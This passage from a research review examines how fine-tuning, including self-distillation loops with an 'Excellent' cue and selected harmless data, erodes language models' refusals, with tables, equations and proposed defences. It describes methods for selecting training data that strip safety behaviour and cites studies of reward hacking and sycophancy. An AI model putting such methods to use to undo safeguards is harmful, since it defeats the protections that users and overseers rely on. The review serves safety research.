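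The controls fit the distribution-gap explanation better than the headline result does. The 20 original answers were presumably very probable under the starting model, and training on them did no harm. In the loop, the model writes its later answers after it has already drifted, and a set of bomb instructions is improbable under the starting model even if the drifted model wrote it. The damage can therefore still be attributed to improbable targets. But by that stage the gap is as much a result of the drift as a cause of it, and knowing that the model wrote its own training text would not have helped anyone predict the harm.

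Ordinary tests would not have revealed the loss of refusals either. The misaligned models kept the general skills that ordinary SFT often damages, and did about as well as before on GSM8K and on a test of following instructions.

Across six Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, off-policy training with the cue "Excellent" raised compliance with harmful requests more in larger models. The smallest became slightly less compliant, while the largest model's compliance rose 64 points on SORRY-Bench and 65 on StrongREJECT. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that larger models respond more strongly to their context, so the same cue shifts their predictions further. Small models also started out more compliant, which left them less room to get worse.

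### Harmless prompts in the loop

A developer might run such a loop on ordinary questions rather than requests for weapons. In one set of runs, researchers replaced some of the 20 harmful prompts with harmless ones from a GPT model, such as a question about how many days are in a leap year. The table gives SORRY-Bench compliance rates, in percent, with "Excellent" as the cue.

| Model and version | Before | 15 harmful, 5 harmless | 10 harmful, 10 harmless | 5 harmful, 15 harmless |
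|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, off-policy | 31.1 | 88.3 | 83.6 | 71.7 |
| Qwen3 14B, on-policy | 31.1 | 48.6 | 48.1 | 14.0 |
| Phi-4 14B, off-policy | 26.1 | 99.3 | 93.5 | 89.6 |
| Phi-4 14B, on-policy | 26.1 | 79.3 | 98.3 | 74.9 |

Five harmful prompts undid most of the refusals in three of the four cases. The researchers write that the mixtures raised compliance less than harmful prompts alone did. That holds for Qwen3, but Phi-4 reached 99.3% compliance on a mixture, above its 94% on harmful prompts alone. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the jump from 79.3% to 98.3% in the last row suggests that results vary a lot between runs.

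Harmless prompts chosen at random had no effect. Harmless prompts chosen for the purpose did raise compliance, and the method of choosing them deserves a closer look, because it shows how much the selector has to know. The researchers took a set of harmful requests and collected two answers to each, a refusal from the starting model ($y^-$) and a compliant answer from a model that the loop had already corrupted ($y^+$). They then defined

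$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\frac{\log p_\theta(y_i^+ \mid x_i)}{|y_i^+|} - \frac{\log p_\theta(y_i^- \mid x_i)}{|y_i^-|}\right]$$

which rises as the model comes to favour the compliant answers. For each harmless prompt in a large pool, they computed the change in the weights, $\Delta\theta$, that one self-distillation step on that prompt would cause. Its score was $\nabla J \cdot \Delta\theta$, the predicted change in $J$. They trained on the highest-scoring prompts, scored the remaining pool again with the updated model, and repeated.

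The training data contains no harmful text, but harmful text guides the selection of that data at every stage, and the selector needs a corrupted model to begin with. The result shows that training on selected harmless questions can remove refusals. It doesn't show that a developer would pick such a set by accident, and the null result for random prompts suggests that this is unlikely, at least over training of that length.

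The same score works poorly as a safeguard. When the researchers trained for 200 updates on the 20 harmless prompts with the lowest scores, Qwen3's compliance fell from 31% to 28% off-policy and 23% on-policy, as they had hoped. But Phi-4's rose from 26% to 55% off-policy and 47% on-policy. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that harmless prompts are safe unless someone selects them for harm. The score predicts the effect of one update from the starting weights, so it may be a poor guide to the effect of 200.

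### Why small steps add up

Shenfeld and colleagues describe self-distillation in a way that helps to explain the drift, although they were not studying refusals. In their account, each update is a step of reinforcement learning with a penalty on distance from the current model $p_k$, not from the starting model $p_0$. The best next model is

$$p_{k+1}(y \mid x) \propto p_k(y \mid x)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

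where $r$ is the implied reward from their method, here with the cue in place of the example answer. With $\beta = 1$, the next model does unprompted exactly what the current one does with the cue in view. If the cue favours the same answers by the same amount in every round, then after $n$ rounds

$$p_n(y \mid x) \propto p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{n\,r(y)}$$

The result after $n$ rounds is the optimum of a single round with the distance penalty divided by $n$. The full penalty applies to each round's step, but nothing limits the total distance.

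An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a model opens its answer to a dangerous request with "Sure" 0.7% of the time (log-odds of −5), and the cue adds 0.5 to the log-odds. The table gives the probability of "Sure" after different numbers of rounds, if the student matches its teacher exactly in every round.

| Rounds | Frozen teacher | Teacher updated every round |
|---|---|---|
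| 0 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 1.1% | 7.6% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 50% |
| 20 | 1.1% | 99.3% |

With the updated teacher, each round moves the model by a KL divergence of at most 0.031, and the 20 rounds add up to 0.25. But the final model's divergence from the starting model is 4.93. For small steps, KL divergence grows with the square of the step, so the divergences of 20 short steps add up to far less than that of one step of the same total length. A developer who checked only that each new model was close to the one before it would see nothing alarming.

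The rewriting method can't drift in this way because the starting model writes the targets once, and they stay fixed. At most, the student can learn to do without the reference what the starting model did with it. Shenfeld and colleagues use a teacher that changes during training, a running average of the student's weights, but it sees a worked example for each prompt. As the student learns the content of an example, seeing it should make less difference to the teacher's output, so training should change the student less and less. The cue "Excellent" has no content to learn, so training with it could keep changing the student.

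Abdel Sadek and colleagues similarly hypothesize that the cue slightly shifts the probabilities of the first few words, and that repeated training on the model's own outputs amplifies the shift. They measured the KL divergence between the starting model and each updated model at every word of the answers to SORRY-Bench. The divergence grew from epoch to epoch, and most of it was in the opening words.

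This measurement doesn't settle the matter, because a model that has gone from refusing to complying must differ in its opening words, whatever caused the change. The explanation also has to account for the control in which the cue alone left the starting models as safe as before or safer. If the cue first shifts a model towards refusing, amplifying that shift should produce more refusals, and this may be what happens with "Do not help with my request". With "Excellent", either the shift reverses during training, or the cue first changes something other than compliance, such as the warmth of the opening, and refusals become less common later. Keeping the first few words close to the starting model's during the loop would test whether they matter, but nobody seems to have tried this here.

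The hypothesis does fit the weaker effect of on-policy training. In *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization*, Talaei, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) taught models new facts and chemistry and measured how far the teacher's predictions diverged from the student's along each answer. When the student wrote the answer, the divergence was high for the first few words and then dropped. On the chemistry questions, it was 17 times lower beyond word 512 than at words 5 to 8. When the teacher wrote the answer, the divergence stayed high throughout, which means larger updates.

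Larger updates also reduced general ability more in these experiments. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost an average of 6.6 points on six general tests after off-policy training and 4.5 after on-policy training. When the student wrote most of the text and the teacher took over only at words where the two strongly disagreed, the loss was 1.4 points. The teacher's weights stayed frozen at their initial values, and none of the six tests involved harmful requests, so the results provide little evidence about drift or refusals.

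### How much weight the numbers can bear

The headline figures describe the worst point of each run. The models stop producing sensible text if the loop goes on long enough, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues discarded every epoch at which a judge model found more than 5% of the answers broken. From the remaining epochs, they picked the one with the highest combined score for harmful compliance on held-out questions. This is a reasonable way to measure how harmful the models can become, but a developer who stopped at an arbitrary epoch might see much less harmful compliance.

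The same rule makes the "Do not help with my request" control more convincing, because that cue caused no misalignment even at its worst epoch.

The learning rate, gradient clipping and number of epochs also differ between reported runs, especially on-policy. The three seeds vary only the random sampling of test answers, so the small error bars don't show how much a second training run would differ. Still, a rise of more than 60 points in two unrelated model families is far larger than any change Fraser and colleagues saw from varying the training seed.

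The rise in SORRY-Bench compliance also somewhat overstates the practical danger, because some of the compliant answers are of little practical use. After off-policy training on five harmful and 15 harmless prompts, Qwen3 fulfilled 71.7% of the SORRY-Bench requests but scored only 17.9% on StrongREJECT. One printed answer, to a request for a guide to killing a polar bear, recommends a broadsword and obsidian-tipped arrows.

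The main experiments also train directly on harmful requests, where the model either refuses or complies. This makes them closer to a developer's safety training than to fine-tuning on Dolly or arithmetic. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only two model families and no model above 32 billion parameters, and that they don't know whether the same drift occurs when the loop is improving a useful skill such as coding. The paper dates from October 2026, and no other group appears to have published a replication yet.

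### Repeated self-training without a cue

Studies of other forms of repeated self-training conflict on whether learning useful skills this way erodes safety. Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, tested two reinforcement learning methods in which a model trains on tasks it largely makes up itself. They trained three small assistants for 500 steps and sent them the harmful requests from AdvBench along the way. Refusal rates began at 96% to 99%, fell by 15 to 20 points within the first 200 steps, and ended at around 70% to 75%. This loss is much larger than the one Cho and colleagues found after reinforcement learning on ordinary mathematics problems. Here too, any penalty on distance is not measured from the starting model.

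Their remedy is to add such an anchor. They identify a small set of internal features, under 2% of the total, that appear to drive refusals, and they penalise any change in those features from their values in the original model. They prove that if the penalty term stays below $\epsilon$, the average probability of refusing changes by at most $C\sqrt{\epsilon}$. They don't specify the constant $C$, and the guarantee holds only if training keeps the term small. But the bound limits the total change in refusal probability however many steps the training takes, which a penalty measured from the previous step can't do.

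In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) found no clear loss of refusals after training Qwen3-8B for three rounds on its own solutions to mathematics problems. A first test with 10 harmful prompts had suggested a 10-point drop, but this disappeared with 50 prompts. Three repetitions of the larger test gave changes of −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points. The researchers conclude only that any real change is smaller than about 11 points. The training was short, at roughly 270 LoRA updates.

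A single round of this training can make a model's behaviour better or worse. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained models to misbehave, for instance by cheating on tests (reward hacking) or agreeing with a user's wrong answers (sycophancy). They then fine-tuned each model on its own answers, in most cases after the model had chosen among several drafts or revised one. Reward hacking usually declined, but sycophancy declined in only 25% of 174 runs. When the model trained on one unselected answer per prompt, reward hacking fell by 7.1 points on average and sycophancy hardly changed.

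They attribute most of these effects to the distribution gap, the difference between the distribution of the training answers and the model's own. They reached this conclusion mainly by elimination, after finding that choosing among drafts made little difference. In their account, the gap can make a model better or worse, depending on which behaviour the new answers favour.

The results on harmful requests look worse. StrongREJECT scores rose in 489 of 494 runs, from an average of 0.003 to 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1. But most of the models were base models that had just been trained on narrow tasks like arithmetic checks, and the initial score of 0.003 may partly reflect an inability to answer anything else. Some of the rise could come from the models recovering that ability.

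### When the text itself breaks down

Loops like these also tend to end in gibberish. In the runs by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, a model trained for long enough went from safe to compliant to broken, for example echoing the cue over and over. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) had already described this kind of breakdown in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They showed that when models train indiscriminately on text from earlier models, the rare parts of the original distribution disappear, which they called "model collapse".

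Collapse of that kind doesn't explain the loss of refusals. A model that nearly always refuses dangerous requests rarely complies, so training on its own plain samples should make it refuse even more consistently. The slight fall in compliance after ordinary SFT on the 20 safe answers is consistent with that. The cue pushes the model away from refusing before the text degrades.

*Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) reports a similar rise and fall in a model's target skill. In that paper, repeated training with a simple reinforcement algorithm makes a model score well on its target measure while damage builds up elsewhere, until the damage outweighs the gains.

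The training signal may not reveal any of this. Xu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, with the majority vote among its own answers as the reward. It collapsed into endless repetition on all three training seeds, after one, two and three updates. On one seed, between the update that damaged the model and the one that made it collapse, the vote became more accurate (from 77.9% to 85.1%) and more unanimous, while the share of test answers that ran to the length limit rose from 47% to 96%.

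## Other explanations for the same results

Rewriting a human answer changes more than its probability, and any of the other changes could help preserve the model's refusals. Researchers have proposed four other causes for the damage harmless data do to safety: the format of the answers, their opening words, how far training moves the model, and the direction in which it moves. None of these rules out the distribution gap, since improbable answers tend to have unusual openings and to move a model a long way. Only a few experiments come close to changing one cause while holding the others fixed, which is necessary to tell them apart.

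### Lists and arithmetic

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, searched for the harmless examples that most damage a model's safety. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples at a time, with five seeds per condition, and had GPT-3.5 score the answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 to 5. The most damaging examples in Alpaca were largely lists and arithmetic, so they tested those formats directly. The compliance rate is the share of answers that scored 5, which was zero before fine-tuning.

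| 100 training examples from Alpaca | Compliance rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.0% | 8.6 |
| Requests for lists | 39.4% | 7.0 |
| Calculations and unit conversions | 56.3% | 10.0 |
| Random, with the answers reformatted as lists | 55.5% | 5.4 |

For comparison, 100 openly harmful examples gave 65.8%.

In the last row, only the layout of the answers changed, while the questions and the content of the answers stayed the same. This could mean that format itself erodes refusals, in which case lists should do so even when the model would have written them unprompted. But the result also fits the distribution-gap explanation. The reformatting included changes such as putting "1." at the start of an answer, and a chat model rarely opens its reply to an ordinary question that way. He and colleagues did not measure perplexity, so the reformatted answers may have been much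 less probable than the originals.

Two other observations slightly favour the format explanation. First, the examples selected with Llama-2-7B-Chat also damaged other models more than random examples did. Llama-3-8B's compliance rate was 57.0% after training on the selected examples and 25.9% after training on random ones, and Gemma-7B's was 49.3% against 34.2%. A distribution gap is specific to one model, so this transfer suggests that something in the text itself matters, although chat models share many habits and the same text may be unusual for all of them. Second, rewriting protected refusals least on arithmetic, as the format explanation would predict, since a restated solution keeps its calculations.

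Newer results suggest that an unusual format isn't necessary. *When Safety Routing Breaks* trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 random Alpaca examples with the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs as He and colleagues, and compliance rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. The test requests and the judge were different, but those differences alone can't explain the gap between 13% and 75%. None of these comparisons varies only length.

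### The opening words

A safety-trained model nearly always refuses with the same few phrases. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training changes little else, and they call this shallow safety alignment. The base version of Llama-2-7B fulfilled 68.6% of the harmful requests in HEx-PHI, but 2.1% when they forced its answers to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". Forcing the safety-trained version to begin with five tokens of a harmful answer had the opposite effect, and it fulfilled 42.1% of the requests.

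*ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats it as known that safety alignment changes a base model's output almost only in the first few tokens. *When Safety Routing Breaks* reports a similar result for models that harmless fine-tuning had already damaged. Making their answers start with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry", without changing the weights, cut compliance from 59.6% to 2.1% in one version of Llama 3.1 and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another. The models had evidently kept some ability to refuse but had become less likely to begin a refusal on their own.

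Qi, Panda and colleagues also explain how harmless data could do this. Llama-2-7B-Chat tends to open its answers to ordinary questions with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas the answers in a fine-tuning set often start directly with the content. The first few target tokens are therefore very improbable under the model, and their gradients are much larger than those of later tokens. They hypothesize that these large updates accidentally disrupt refusals, which begin at the same positions. This fits the timing of the effect: ten training steps on SAMSum, a dataset of chat summaries, raised compliance from 1.5% to 22.1%, and more than 600 steps only brought it to 25.5%.

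This explanation is more a narrower version of the distribution gap than a rival to it, with only the improbable words at the start of an answer mattering. It predicts that an answer with a predictable opening will do little harm, however improbable the rest is. Liu and colleagues came close to testing this when they added a fixed opening sentence to human answers, which protected Llama-2 about as well as rewriting the whole answer did.

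Qi, Panda and colleagues tried a different test, which keeps the training answers and restrains how much the model can learn from their openings. Let $r_t$ be the probability that the model in training gives to target word $t$, divided by the probability that the starting model gave it. Their loss multiplies the ordinary gradient for that word by

$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + r_t^{\beta_t}}$$

Here $\beta_t$ sets how strict the limit is. At the start of training $r_t = 1$ and the weight is 1, so the loss behaves like ordinary SFT. Once a token has become three times as probable as it was at the start, the weight falls to 0.2 if $\beta_t = 2$ but only to 0.94 if $\beta_t = 0.1$. They set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

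Because the limit has no effect at the very beginning, they added a warmup that gradually raises the learning rate over the first ten steps. An appendix reports the effect of each change separately on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The figures are compliance rates after training, compared with 1.5% before.

| Training method | SAMSum | Database queries | 100 harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 23.4% | 15.4% | 88.9% |
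| Ordinary SFT with warmup | 3.8% | 3.3% | 89.4% |
| Limit on the opening words, no warmup | 23.1% | 2.0% | 29.1% |
| Limit on the opening words, with warmup | 3.2% | 3.2% | 4.6% |

They conclude that the protection comes mostly from the limit. This holds for the harmful examples, where warmup alone did nothing. For harmless data, warmup alone gave nearly all the protection, and on SAMSum the limit alone gave none. Warmup does not change how improbable the training answers are, and the model learned to summarise just as well with it (a score of 51.9 against 51.7). So a model can keep its refusals despite a large distribution gap. The gap may erode them mainly when the first training steps are too big, and some of the damage in other studies might disappear with ten gentler steps. However, warmup shrinks the early steps for every word in the answer, so this result is not evidence that the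 opening words are special.

Another of their experiments changes the model but not the fine-tuning data. They used 256 harmful requests to train Llama-2-7B-Chat to return to a refusal after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, and mixed in the model's own answers to Alpaca questions to keep its other behavior the same. Ordinary fine-tuning on SAMSum then raised compliance with harmful requests to only 2.1%, compared with 23.4% for the unmodified model. The SAMSum answers were presumably about as improbable for both models. How deeply a model has learned to refuse therefore seems to matter as much as how far the fine-tuning text is from what it would have written.

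### How far the model moves

Fine-tuning may do more damage the further it moves the model, in which case the source of the answers matters only because answers the model was unlikely to write move it further. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) plotted safety against this distance in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*. They first gave several models safety training by reinforcement learning, with an automatic safety score as the reward. They then fine-tuned the models on Alpaca or GSM8K with many different settings, and measured distance as the average KL divergence per token between each fine-tuned model and its starting point.

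The safety reward fell as the KL divergence grew. For Mistral, the researchers tried 48 combinations of LoRA or full training, learning rate, dataset and number of epochs, and most runs ended with a KL divergence between 0.02 and 0.3. Above about 0.3, the models' helpfulness collapsed as well. If the researchers measured the KL divergence on the same safety prompts as the reward, the two measures partly overlap, as in the mixing experiment by Yang and colleagues.

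The same study also contains the best evidence that distance is not enough. Its main contribution is a form of safety training meant to survive later fine-tuning. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward. The new method, FRPO, maximises the worst average reward that any model within a fixed KL distance could have. The mathematics reduces this to maximising

$$-\lambda \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\lambda}\right]$$

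where $r$ is the reward of an answer and a smaller $\lambda$ penalises bad answers more heavily. Suppose one model always earns a reward of 0.8, and another earns 1 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise. The second has the higher average, 0.9. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the first scores 0.8 on the new objective and the second only about 0.45, because a small shift towards its rare bad answers would cost it a lot.

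Models trained this way kept more of their safety reward than conventionally trained ones at the same KL distance. They also learned the new task equally well, with Mistral reaching 56.2% accuracy on GSM8K with the new method and 55.5% without it. Larger models lost less safety than smaller ones at a given distance. Two models at the same KL distance can therefore differ in what they refuse. Similarly, Qi, Panda and colleagues found that the same data harmed one model and hardly affected another.

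How far training moves a model's weights can affect safety even when the training answers stay the same. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, full training on 100 Alpaca examples raised Llama 3.1's compliance with harmful requests to 75.4%, while LoRA training on the same examples left it at 2.4%, below where it started. The answers were identical, so the gap between them and what the model would have written can't explain the difference. Limiting the update with LoRA mostly delayed the damage, since compliance after 5,000 examples was 44.8% with LoRA and 71.2% with full training. Full training at that learning rate also harmed the model's general abilities. After 5,000 examples, its score on a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge had fallen from 68.6% to 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

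Nobody seems to have run the reverse experiment for refusals, which would train one model on human answers and another on its own answers until both had changed by the same amount, then compare their refusals. The closest is the run in which Wu and colleagues limited the size of the weight change, but they measured other skills.

### Which way it moves

A step of training can also be large and harmless if it points away from anything the refusals depend on. Write $g(z)$ for the gradient of the loss on a training example $z$. After one small step on $z$ with learning rate $\eta$, the loss on some other example $z'$ falls by approximately

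$$\eta\, g(z) \cdot g(z') = \eta\, \|g(z)\|\, \|g(z')\| \cos\phi$$

where $\phi$ is the angle between the two gradients. Let $z'$ be a bomb request with a compliant answer. If the cosine is positive, training on a harmless question makes the bomb recipe more probable. The distribution gap mostly affects $\|g(z)\|$, the length of the step, while the cosine depends on what the step changes. An improbable answer could therefore be safe to train on, and a fairly probable one dangerous, depending on the angle.

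He and colleagues used this formula to choose their examples. They scored each one by how closely its gradient matched the average gradient of ten harmful answers, minus how closely it matched the average gradient of safe answers to the same requests. They used only the first ten tokens because they found those gradients more informative, which is another sign that the explanations overlap. They also rescaled every gradient to the same length, so gradient size, which a distribution gap would increase, did not affect the score. The 100 highest-scoring Alpaca examples still raised compliance to 66.5%, compared with 3.8% for the 100 lowest-scoring examples and 13.0% for random ones. This is good evidence that gradient direction matters separately from size, though the high-scoring answers may also have been less probable.

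*When Safety Routing Breaks* argues that such gradient conflict affects how bad the damage is but isn't necessary for it. The study fine-tuned three versions of Llama 3.1, one as released and two with extra safety training, on 100 Alpaca examples. It picked the low-conflict sets using He and colleagues' method and a later one.

| Version of Llama 3.1 | Random examples | Low conflict, first method | Low conflict, later method |
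|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| With 256 safety examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| With 10,000 safety examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Choosing low-conflict examples usually lowered compliance, by up to 29 points, but never below 52%. In one case the low-conflict set did more damage than the random one. The study concludes that ordinary drift is enough to break refusals, whichever examples cause it.

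That conclusion may be premature. As described, the study's first method ranked examples only by their similarity to harmful gradients. He and colleagues had already tried this and found that it fails. Their lowest-ranked examples gave a compliance rate of 53.1%, almost the same as the figures in the table, and the rate dropped to 3.8% only when they also compared each example with safe answers. So the low-conflict sets may not have been low in the kind of conflict that affects safety. Repeating the comparison on Llama 3.1 with both harmful and safe reference points would take little compute, and if compliance still exceeded 50%, the case for ordinary drift would be much stronger.

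Researchers can also look for direction in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads each word. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) uses a persona vector, a method introduced by Chen and colleagues (2025). To build one, researchers run the model over answers that show a trait, such as malice, and over answers that show its opposite, then subtract the second group's average activations from the first's. The resulting vector points towards the trait.

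A vector like this can be used to forecast how a dataset will change a model. The method compares the model's activations on each training answer with those on its own answer to the same prompt, and measures how far the difference points along the vector. This would measure the distribution gap in only one direction, so it could differ between two datasets of equal perplexity. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) applies a related idea during training, using seven such directions from the starting model to track its drift. For refusals, it would be useful to compare harmless datasets with the same perplexity but different projections on a refusal direction.

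### Changing the prompt and keeping the answer

Unlike remedies that rewrite or regenerate answers, inoculation prompting keeps the original answers and changes the training prompts. Two groups developed the method at the same time and published it under the same name in October 2025. Before fine-tuning, the researchers add to each prompt an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour. They remove the instruction when they test the model.

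In their simplest experiment in *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on arithmetic solutions written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then also answered unrelated questions in Spanish and in capitals. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", it still often learned to use capitals but kept answering in English.

This comes close to a direct test of the distribution-gap explanation. The answer $y$ is the same word for word in both conditions. Only the prompt changes, from $x$ to $x'$, which raises the probability $p(y \mid x')$ above $p(y \mid x)$. Tan and colleagues explain the effect in these terms, arguing that the instruction makes the answers less surprising and so reduces the pressure on training to change the model in general. Grant and colleagues later confirmed the first part of this explanation when they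 found that their inoculation prompts lowered the loss on the training answers.

The other group, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, sketch the idea as an equation. Let $T^*$ be how strongly the training answers show a trait, $T_0$ how strongly the starting model shows it without any instruction, and $T_s$ how strongly it shows it when instructed. Training with the instruction then changes the uninstructed model's trait by

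$$\Delta T = k\,(T^* - T_s)$$

where $k$ is the share of the change that carries over to prompts without the instruction. Suppose the training answers score 90 for flattery and the model normally scores 5. Ordinary fine-tuning raises it by 85. If the instruction alone gets the model to 60, there are only 30 points left to learn, and the uninstructed model ends at 35 if all of it carries over. A stronger instruction should therefore protect better. In four of five settings it did, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, a base model ignored the instructions altogether, so their strength predicted nothing.

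In the most relevant experiment on harmless data, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that expressed odd tastes in art and music, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model then sometimes gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Training on popular tastes in the same format had no such effect. The odd answers were surely less probable, but their oddness may also suggest a contrary character. Including "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in the training prompt substantially reduced the effect.

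Another explanation of inoculation is that the model learns the behaviour in full but ties it to the instruction, so removing the instruction hides it. If that were the whole explanation, any distinctive prompt should work, but distinctive prompts mostly don't. Grant and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on malicious answers, which gave it a score of about 92 out of 100 for malice. Using three malicious instructions in rotation lowered the score to about 32, while neutral instructions left it at 95% of the undefended score. The hiding explanation is still partly right. Some of Tan and colleagues' inoculated models that had learned to write insecure code became misaligned again when given the system prompt "You write secure code".

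Preventative steering, a related method, doesn't fit the simple version of the gap explanation well. It adds the persona vector for the unwanted trait to the model's activations during training and removes it afterwards. At strengths that protected the model, steering could raise the loss on the training answers, which made them more surprising, yet the model still didn't learn the trait. This is probably because the gap has a sign. If the data use a malicious phrase 90% of the time and the model uses it 10% of the time, the gradient from the first section is $0.1 - 0.9 = -0.8$, and training makes the phrase more likely. If steering has already raised the model's rate to 99%, the gradient is $+0.09$, and training makes the phrase less likely. Perplexity doesn't measure this direction. Grant and colleagues found the same reversal in the gradient along the persona vector, and forcing the gradient's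 sign changed how much of the trait the model learned. But removing the gradient's component along that vector left the protection from inoculation prompts intact, so direction doesn't explain everything either.

Inoculation experiments provide little evidence about refusals. Wichers and colleagues trained models on code that cheats its tests, with and without inoculation, and then sent them harmful requests. The inoculated versions of Mixtral and Qwen 2 complied slightly less often than the others, but the inoculated Qwen 2.5 complied more often. These models had also learned an undesirable behaviour, and two of the three were base models with few refusals to protect. The missing test would involve training a model on Dolly or Alpaca with an instruction such as "Answer in one plain sentence, with no greeting", then sending it harmful requests without that instruction. The instruction would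 make many of the human answers more probable without changing their wording.
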